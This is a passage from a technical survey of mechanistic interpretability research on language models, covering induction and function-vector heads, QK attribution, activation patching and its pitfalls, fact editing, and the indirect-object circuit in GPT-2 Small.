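Researchers nevertheless came to regard induction heads as the main source of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) trace this view to 2022 experiments on models with one to three layers. During training, induction heads appeared when in-context learning improved, and removing them made it worse. But the researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Long texts repeat many names and phrases, which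 induction heads can help predict, so this measure may not reflect how well a model learns a task from examples.

The competing explanation involves function vectors, which represent a task such as "make this plural". Researchers extract one by averaging the outputs of certain heads over many prompts for the same task. Adding the vector to a run without useful examples can make the model perform the task. To find the heads, Yin and Steinhardt took prompts $\tilde p$ with shuffled answers and replaced one head's output with $\bar a^{\,t}$, its average on correct prompts for task $t$. The head's score is the resulting change in the model's output for the right answer $y$:

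$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

One study compared heads' induction and function-vector scores in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The induction score was based on a head's attention on repeated random tokens. In seven models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both scores, and in the others the overlap between the two groups was 5 to 15 per cent. The scores were still correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

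Yin and Steinhardt then ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and tested the models on prompts with ten examples. Removing function-vector heads hurt performance more, particularly in larger models, but removing induction heads also hurt it. To separate the two effects, they repeated the test, removing each kind of head while sparing the top heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. On the older measure, induction heads mattered more in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as the models got larger.

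Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on learning from examples, but chose induction heads for an attention pattern on random text, which gives function-vector heads some advantage. The result isn't circular, because they used separate tasks to choose the heads and to test them. It is good evidence that trained models of this size can do without pure induction heads on short tasks with examples, but it doesn't show that induction is irrelevant to such tasks.

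Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction could matter as a step in training toward the more complex function-vector mechanism. In the Pythia models, which have published checkpoints from throughout training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Accuracy from examples began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change the other way. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall as they attend more to other patterns. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also hurt the models, which is hard to explain if that alternative is right. Preventing induction heads from forming during training would be a better test, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to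 future work.

The boundary between the two kinds is also blurry in individual models. According to *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), the most influential heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Some are induction heads, while others show this pattern on prompts with examples but not on repeated random tokens.

### Attention scores as pairs of features

An induction score records that a head attends to the right token, but in ordinary text there may be several reasons for it to do so. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, list those reasons with a method called QK attribution. They use a sparse autoencoder to write the stream at each position as a sum of features $f_i$ with strengths $z_i$, plus a bias and an error. Because the score is bilinear, it splits into one term for every pair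 of a query-side and a key-side feature:

$$s_{tj} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{i,k} z_i(t)\, z_k(j)\; f_i^\top W_{QK} f_k \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or error}$$

Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs account for the score. With rotary encoding, the middle matrix also depends on the distance between the two positions. The method explains scores rather than attention weights, so an analyst still has to inspect the other positions by hand to find out why they received less weight.

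Kamath and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". Earlier methods had shown only that information moved from the first "Sally" to the output. The heads that carried it responded, on the key side, to features for names in general and to a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. These heads therefore matched partly by meaning, whereas the textbook induction circuit matches identical tokens.

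The preparatory step also differed from the textbook version. At the first "Sally", "first name" features on the query side matched features on "Aunt" that represent a title before a name. The heads then copied to "Sally" the information that the previous token was "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, which should matter when a text contains several names with titles.

To test the account, the researchers reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally", but only where it entered the QK circuits of the relevant heads, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. The OV circuits still received the original information. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers had to intervene on so many heads partly because later heads compensated for the ones they changed.

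One head can combine several matches. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", where the second mention stops at "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key. Separately, aunt-or-uncle features matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contributed little. Even this simple completion therefore takes at least two independent feature pairs to describe, and Kamath and colleagues saw several more.

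The second case was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answered "B". On the key side, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature at the tokens for option B. Part of the attention score came from the query's constant bias, so these heads tended to attend to correct answers in any context. A query feature that represented being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthened this tendency, and the OV circuit copied the option's letter.

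Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and, in some runs, also adding it to option A or C. They report that the experiments support the mechanism. However, their account starts after the model has already marked 1945 as correct. Features for "1945" and "end of World War 2" seem to contribute to that mark, but the autoencoder's errors obscured how the information moved between tokens.

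In a third case, the heads themselves seem to do the checking. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the right colour and then compares it with the stated one. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention moved from the first group to the second and the answer changed to "No". The same heads behaved similarly on the sum 18 + 5 = 23.

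QK attribution can only be as good as its dictionary of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid the dictionary by comparing queries and keys directly. They average the product of query and key over cases where a chosen property matches, and subtract the average over cases where it doesn't:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

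If everything else stays the same on average, only the directions that carry the property remain. A standard matrix decomposition then finds those directions and shows how many there are. On small attention heads trained on artificial data, the method found the correct number as long as the head had enough dimensions to represent its properties separately.

Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that attend to list items of a requested category, such as fruits. Each of five categories took up a single direction. Swapping two items' coordinates in the space of those five directions moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other.

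They also gave the model lists of objects and the boxes that held them, then asked which box held a particular object. Two or three dimensions encoded an object's place in the order, and nine or ten encoded which object it was. Changing either set moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. The method also splits each score into a part for each property and a remainder, which shows how much the chosen properties leave unexplained. But an analyst has to choose the properties in advance, and the head may respond to others that nobody tested.

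### Heads on ordinary text

All of these experiments started with a task and looked for heads involved in it. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) instead started with the head, using a tool that shows where it attends across a large body of text and which features contribute to individual attention scores. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found that a head's behaviour across ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

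One head came close to the textbook description. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query contained a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contained one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would copy the token it found. Only the QK circuit differed, because it matched sounds instead of identical tokens.

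Earlier work had found that a second head helps to measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text it had two other functions. Haiku's tokeniser splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attended from the second part to the first. It did the same for long words split into several tokens. The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three functions, which makes a hidden common purpose unlikely. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They could not have predicted those limits from the features involved, even after finding that the head attended between the parts of a year.

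By contrast, the head that selected answers in the multiple-choice case also helped to label the sentiment of a text and to continue a dialogue, and none of the passages that activated it most contained a multiple-choice question. In both tasks, it seemed to attend to content that the model had marked as relevant to what came next. Different features were active in each setting, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues lean towards a single general function, but they have no description precise enough to test on every example. "Answer-selection head" would be a misleading name, even though the multiple-choice account may be right about what the head does on those questions.

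The fourth head attended between places, people and teams in ways that made little sense at first. Luger and colleagues suspected that it connected things that did not belong together. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each claimed five cities were in the same country when one was not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

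The head's weights may explain this behaviour. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the average is −0.47, while for foreign cities it is close to zero. The head thus gives low scores to a country's own cities, which leaves the foreign city with the largest softmax weight. But when Luger and colleagues went back to ordinary text, many passages did not fit this pattern, because some had nothing to do with places and others had attention between places in the same region. The 98 per cent success rate came from sentences written to test one idea, so it is weak evidence of how much of the head's behaviour that idea explains.

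Prompts taken from real text reduce this risk, though the result is less detailed. Katzy and colleagues collected Java code and recorded attention patterns in StarCoder2, a family of programming models. They could predict from the patterns alone whether a completion would be correct, with 55 to 70 per cent accuracy depending on the task. Removing a few of the heads the analysis identified raised the model's accuracy by up to 13.6 per cent, but removing too many made it collapse. The method identifies heads worth studying but doesn't explain what they do.

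Even in a single passage, a reader may not be able to tell from the tokens why a head attends where it does. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the place-related head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Luger and colleagues found a feature for Zambia at that "a". An earlier head had attended from the "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written the feature into the stream, another case of K-composition. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27.

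## Activation patching

When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", every activation that depended on those words could change. In activation patching, a researcher instead copies a single activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes.

As Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the method takes three runs:

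1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher replaces one activation with the stored one, for example the output of one MLP at the last token of the landmark's name. The later layers then run as usual.

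Suppose the logit of " Paris" minus the logit of " Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2.6 in the patched run. The share of the gap that the patch recovers is

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2.6-(-3)}{4-(-3)} = 0.8$$

Restoring this one activation recovers 80 per cent of the difference and changes the answer from " Rome" to " Paris". The researcher would repeat the test for other layers and positions and average the results over many pairs of prompts.

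The shares for different components need not add up to 100 per cent. An activation from layer 9 reflects what the first eight layers computed from the clean prompt, so restoring it can bring back the answer even if the model looked up the city earlier. A share can also exceed 100 per cent or be negative. A patched difference of 5 would give 114 per cent, and one of −4 would give −14 per cent.

Patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts here are in English and ask for a location, so the test can't find the components that handle the language or the request for a location. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest other pairs for other questions. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would help find where the model represents the language, and a pair ending in "the city of" and "the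 country of" would help find where it selects which fact to recall.

### Restoring and corrupting

The example restores a clean activation in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. In noising, they do the opposite, inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the model still gives the correct answer. Despite the names, neither has to involve random noise.

Heimersheim and Nanda show with simple logic gates that the two tests answer different questions. Suppose the answer depends on two heads, A and B. If an AND gate joins them, the logit difference is 4 when both outputs are clean and −3 otherwise. If an OR gate joins them, one clean output is enough for a difference of 4. Patching head A alone then gives these logit differences:

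| | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | −3 (no recovery) | −3 (complete loss) |
| A OR B | 4 (complete recovery) | 4 (no loss) |

Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, but misses head A in the AND case because B is still corrupted. Corrupting an activation tests whether it is necessary, but misses head A in the OR case because B is still clean. In real transformers, a later head that depends on an earlier one can act like an AND gate, and redundant heads can act like an OR gate.

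Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the two effects differ by an interaction term:

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{A restored}} - Y_{\text{A corrupted}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $Y$ is the output of each run. In the AND case the term is 4 + 3 + 3 − 3 = 7, and in the OR case it is 4 − 4 − 4 − 3 = −7. The effect of corrupting A equals the effect of restoring it plus this term. A positive value means the rest of the model amplifies the head's effect.

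The interaction is small if the two prompts produce similar activations or if the later layers respond almost linearly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads in GPT-2 Small by each test. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, but about 0.51 on two tasks with less similar prompts. On those two tasks, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, so the choice of direction largely determined which heads looked important.

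### Choices that change the result

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a version of patching called causal tracing to study how GPT models recall facts. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, then restored clean activations. Restoring MLP activations had the largest effect in the early-middle layers at the subject's last token, so they proposed that the model recalls facts there.

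Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead swapped the subject for a similar one, as in the Colosseum example, the peak was hardly noticeable. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap. Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak. With noise, windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects.

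Noise may disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with the missing fact. Zhang and Nanda studied the indirect-object task, in which a model completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer put 58 per cent of their attention on the correct name. With noise, the two names received 26 and 21 per cent. Restoring the earlier heads that steer this attention recovered the full logit difference after a token swap but only 49 per cent of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps where possible, though they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, the swap gave a sharper peak than noise did.

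The choice of measure also affects which heads patching can detect. Some heads work against the correct answer, and measuring probability can miss them because probability can't go below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the correct name had an average probability of 3 per cent after corruption, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Patching one of these heads lowered it by 2.2 points, which was too little to meet their detection threshold, but they did detect the head when they measured the logit difference.

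Logit differences can also show recovery when a patch has only damaged the model. In the Colosseum example, a patch that broke the model and left it with no preference between " Paris" and " Rome" would raise the difference from −3 to 0, which the formula would count as 43 per cent recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching unrelated activations as a control.

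Ablation requires choosing a value to replace the activation. Suppose a head adds 10 to the logit difference on the clean prompt, 8 on the corrupted prompt and 9 on average over many texts. If no later component responds to the change, zero ablation lowers the difference by 10, mean ablation by 1, and resample ablation, which inserts the activation from the corrupted prompt, by 2. Most of the 10 that zero ablation removes is a constant that the head adds regardless of the landmark. Zero may also be a value that the head never produces. According to Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, mean ablation reduces this risk. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer activations from a real second prompt because the researcher can then choose which property to change.

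### Single connections and faster estimates

Patching a head's output changes the input to every later component that reads it, while path patching changes the input to only one of them. Path patching therefore distinguishes a head that affects the model's output only through an MLP from one that also affects it directly while the MLP amplifies that effect. Ordinary patching can give the same result for both heads.

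Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting one part at a time shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. Restoring one part at a time finds only the neuron, since its clean activation already combines both words. Path patching can show that restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough.

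Patching the connections between heads takes many more runs than patching individual heads. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, and each connection needs its own patched run for every pair of prompts. That count leaves out the MLPs and the separate connections to a head's queries, keys and values.

Attribution patching estimates the effects from a gradient instead. If $M$ is the logit difference and $h$ is an activation, the estimated effect of restoring $h$ is

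$$\Delta M \approx (h_{\text{clean}}-h_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial h}$$

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. According to Barez and colleagues, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection in the model.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between the two activations, which can be badly wrong when a softmax is involved. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and restoring its query changes the score of the right token, relative to the other, from −6 to 6. Its attention weight on the right token rises from 0.2 to 99.8 per cent. But the softmax is almost flat at −6, so the gradient predicts a rise of only 3 percentage points. Researchers often check the highest-scoring components with exact patching, but they would miss this head because its estimate is so low. Some variants reduce the error by averaging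 gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

### Activations outside the normal range

A patched run can give later layers a combination of activations that no real text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens when a patch replaces only part of an activation. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues also measured abnormal activations produced by three widely used methods, including reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder.

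Unusual activations are harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but they can mislead a researcher if they produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input changed its classification to A, which looks like evidence that the network uses this direction. But for one of the two possible class B inputs, the change came entirely from a hidden unit that was inactive on every normal input.

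In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They added hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts. By switching them off, they could tell which successful interventions had depended on the pathways.

Measuring how far a patched activation was from normal ones did not reliably identify these interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", those that succeeded through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than those that succeeded through the model's own computation. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags suspicious patches by their Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how normal activations vary. In Liu and Chen's tests, this distance had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance.

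Their own test restricts each later MLP neuron to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. They applied it to the original models on up to three tasks each. No successful patch of a full activation lost more than a typical logit difference from a normal run. This is reassuring about abnormal activity in individual neurons, since the test caught 80 to 94 per cent of the known cases. But it caught at most 2.6 per cent of cases where every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal, so it could have missed reliance on such combinations.

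A control position can also help test whether an intervention's effect comes from general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions at two neighbouring positions in Gemma 3 pushed activations about equally far from normal, but had very different effects on the confidence the model expressed. General disruption should have produced similar effects at both positions.

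### Patches that activate a dormant direction

Patching a full activation can identify a component but not the feature inside it that matters. Researchers therefore often patch along a single direction $v$ of length 1, replacing only that part of the activation $h_B$ with the corresponding part of $h_A$:

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can create an illusion. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, but no later component reads it. The second could change the answer, but is zero on both prompts. If $h_A=(2,0)$, $h_B=(-2,0)$ and $v=(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the formula gives a patched activation of $(0,2)$. The second coordinate is now active, so the model may answer " Paris" as if $v$ stored the landmark.

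Patching the full activation would give (2, 0), leaving the second coordinate at zero and the answer unchanged. A direction is therefore suspect if patching it has a much larger effect than patching its whole component. The component might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely as a general explanation.

The illusion can easily arise in MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix that converts an MLP's 3,072 neurons back to 768 numbers necessarily discards at least 2,304 dimensions, and activations along some of these may differ between the prompts. On the indirect-object task, Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to search for a direction that encoded the positions of the names. They found one in an MLP layer that earlier researchers had judged to contribute almost nothing. They also found a direction that actually carried this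 information, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They think patches to directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice, and Liu and Chen's experiments provide evidence for both sides. When they added a hidden pathway that drove individual units outside their normal range, a trained search for a direction often found that pathway. On the "he" or "she" task, 81 to 100 per cent of the search's successes depended mainly on the pathway. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from under 10 per cent in GPT-2 Small to between 47 and 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Penalising unusual activity in later layers of GPT-2 Small reduced the share on the "he" or "she" task from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent.

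In the original models, by contrast, at most 0.8 per cent of successes from an ordinary search relied on individual neurons outside their normal range. Liu and Chen then prevented the search from using the direction it had found before, along with at least the activations' main axis of variation. None of the 2,232 remaining successes in Pythia-6.9B relied on such neurons, but 49 of 154 on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B did. A search can evidently use a dormant pathway if an easy one exists, but there is little evidence so far that this happens often in ordinary models. The concern also applies to concept injection and to swaps of Jacobian-lens coordinates, since both change only part of an activation.

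### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit a fact, then made a rank-one edit, which adds a matrix built from two vectors to an MLP's weights. If the location is right, editing there should work better than editing elsewhere. But Hase and colleagues (2023) found that such edits could succeed even in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored.

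The algebra of a simple rank-one edit makes this less surprising. Let $k$ be the input that an MLP's weight matrix $W$ receives for the Eiffel Tower, and $y$ an output that would make the model answer " Rome". The edited matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{(y-Wk)\,k^\top}{\lVert k\rVert^2}$$

For the input $k$, this matrix outputs exactly $y$, whatever $W$ contained before. A successful edit therefore shows that later layers respond to $y$, but not that the original matrix stored the city.

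Makelov and colleagues connect this with their illusion by showing that a patch along one direction has an approximately equivalent rank-one edit. An edit can therefore also work by activating a dormant pathway, which would explain Hase and colleagues' result even if causal tracing had found the right place. But Zhang and Nanda's experiments give a separate reason to doubt the location, because the peak that supported it depended on using noise and on restoring several layers together.

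Patching and editing also serve different purposes. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes activation patching as a way to find where information takes effect during a run, which may not be where the responsible weights are. Changing one answer does not mean that the model has a new belief about the world. Makelov and colleagues cite two 2023 studies in which editing a fact often failed to change the model's answers about other facts that followed from it.

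### When later heads compensate

Ablating a head can cause later components to compensate for part of its effect. McGrath and colleagues named this self-repair the hydra effect in 2023, and Heimersheim and Nanda report that it made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution in that study. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and later heads replace 1.4 of it, ablation lowers the logit difference by only 0.6. The head will probably still stand out, but its measured importance is less than a third of its direct contribution. Path patching can reveal the rest by changing only the connection from the head to the output. The later heads' inputs then stay the same, so they don't compensate, and the drop is close to 2.0.

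The backup heads are harder to find. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, they seem unimportant until a researcher ablates the heads that normally copy the answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues traced their low scores to a negative interaction term, as in the OR example. Ranking heads by the restoring test removes that term, but heads that detect repeated names or copy information from the previous token then score close to zero. These heads matter only when other heads are active too. No single ranking found all the heads known to take part in the task.

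Adding up the effects of individual heads doesn't solve the problem. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with activations from prompts with different names, the logit difference fell by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as the circuit for this task reduced it more, by at least 4.7. Testing every combination would reveal such interactions, but GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers found the backup heads because they already had a hypothesis about which heads did the same job, so they knew which ones to ablate together.

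## Circuits for single tasks

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the backup heads while trying to identify every attention head that GPT-2 Small uses on the indirect-object task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they identified 26 heads in seven classes and worked out how the heads pass information to one another. Researchers still test circuit-finding methods on this task more than on any other.

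### How "Mary" wins

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues built 100,000 such prompts from 15 sentence templates. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. The model does less well in some other tests. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent accuracy on the same task.

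Wang and colleagues started at the output and used path patching to find which heads affected it, then which heads affected those, and so on. In the order in which the model runs, the circuit works as follows (9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from 0):

1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend to the first "John". They write a signal that the name is a repeat and where it appeared before.
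2. Two previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) have copied information about the first "John" to the word after it, "went". Four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) use this to attend from the second "John" to "went". Here their output serves as another signal about the repeated name, not as a prediction of "went".
3. At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend mainly to the second "John" and copy these signals to the final position. The S stands for the subject of the sentence, John.
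4. Three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) read the signals through their queries, which steers their attention away from "John". They attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.
5. Two negative name-mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names in the same way but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's losses when it is wrong.

The other eight are the backup heads, or backup name movers.

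On average, the name movers put 59 per cent of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. For each name mover, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. For the negative name movers, the figure was 98 per cent with the sign of the OV matrix reversed.

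The S-inhibition heads write two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in these heads' outputs from altered prompts. When they swapped the first two names, which reverses only the position signal, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". When they used random names in the same positions, it fell only to 2.45. Six such combinations roughly fit the formula

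$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name signal. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John", but they didn't settle the question. In 2024, other researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2 Small's attention layers and found that the signal instead encodes where the name first appeared relative to "and". Of the three layer 5 features with the largest effects on the logit difference, two were active on repeated names that had first appeared just before "and", and the third on repeated names that had first appeared just after it.

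The researchers then tested this idea without the autoencoders. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 with those from other prompts. These prompts had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The model kept about 93 per cent of its logit difference, measured against a baseline with those outputs set to zero. When the researchers changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43 per cent. So the signal depends heavily on the word "and", which nobody had noticed from the heads' attention patterns.

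The finding also changes the description of the S-inhibition heads. Their signal steers a name mover away from the name after "and" in "When Mary and John", but towards that name in "When John and Mary", so the S-inhibition head promotes the right answer as well as suppressing the wrong one. The evidence comes from a single pair of heads, 8.6 and 9.9, where eight pairs of features explained 62 per cent of the variance in attention scores. The researchers could not redo the whole circuit because the autoencoders for layer 0 and for layers 7 onwards distorted the model's behaviour too much.

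### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit, one of which is faithfulness. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ the circuit's, measured with every head outside the circuit replaced by its average output on similar sentences with three unrelated names. A circuit is faithful if $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small. For their circuit of 26 heads, the difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. They left the MLPs in place throughout, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads are not a complete mechanism.

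A circuit can pass this test even if it leaves out parts that the model uses. If two separate circuits work like the inputs of an OR gate, each is faithful, but an explanation that mentions only one is incomplete. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

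In a complete circuit, this stays small for every choice of $K$. In the example, removing the known circuit would leave nothing in $C$, while the full model would still answer correctly.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They then identified eight backup heads, the ones that contributed most after the removal. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend more to "John". With these heads included, the circuit passed the test when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search that added heads to $K$ one at a time to maximise the gap found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from different classes in ways that Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret.

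The third test, minimality, checks for unnecessary heads. For each head $v$ there should be a set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value, which is a low bar.

Faithfulness was the least informative of the three criteria. A simpler circuit with 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads among others, came closer to the full model (within 0.1) than the 26-head circuit did. The completeness test on random sets revealed the simpler circuit's gaps, but the more aggressive search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

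The proposed mechanism also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

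### Automated circuit discovery

Automated methods treat the model as a graph. The nodes are usually heads and MLPs, and edges connect each node's output to the inputs of later nodes. GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 edges if a head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs. A program searches for a small set of edges that preserves the behaviour when all the others are ablated.

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works backwards from the output. It ablates one edge at a time and permanently removes the edge if the model's output distribution changes by less than a threshold. Because this takes many runs, later methods often score the edges with attribution patching, or with its averaged-gradient variant, and keep the highest-scoring ones.

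A third approach learns a mask, with a value $m_e$ between 0 and 1 for every edge $e$. Low values mean that the program ablates the edge more fully or more often. Training minimises a loss such as

$$\mathcal{L}(m)=\mathrm{KL}(M\,\Vert\,C_m)+\lambda\sum_e m_e$$

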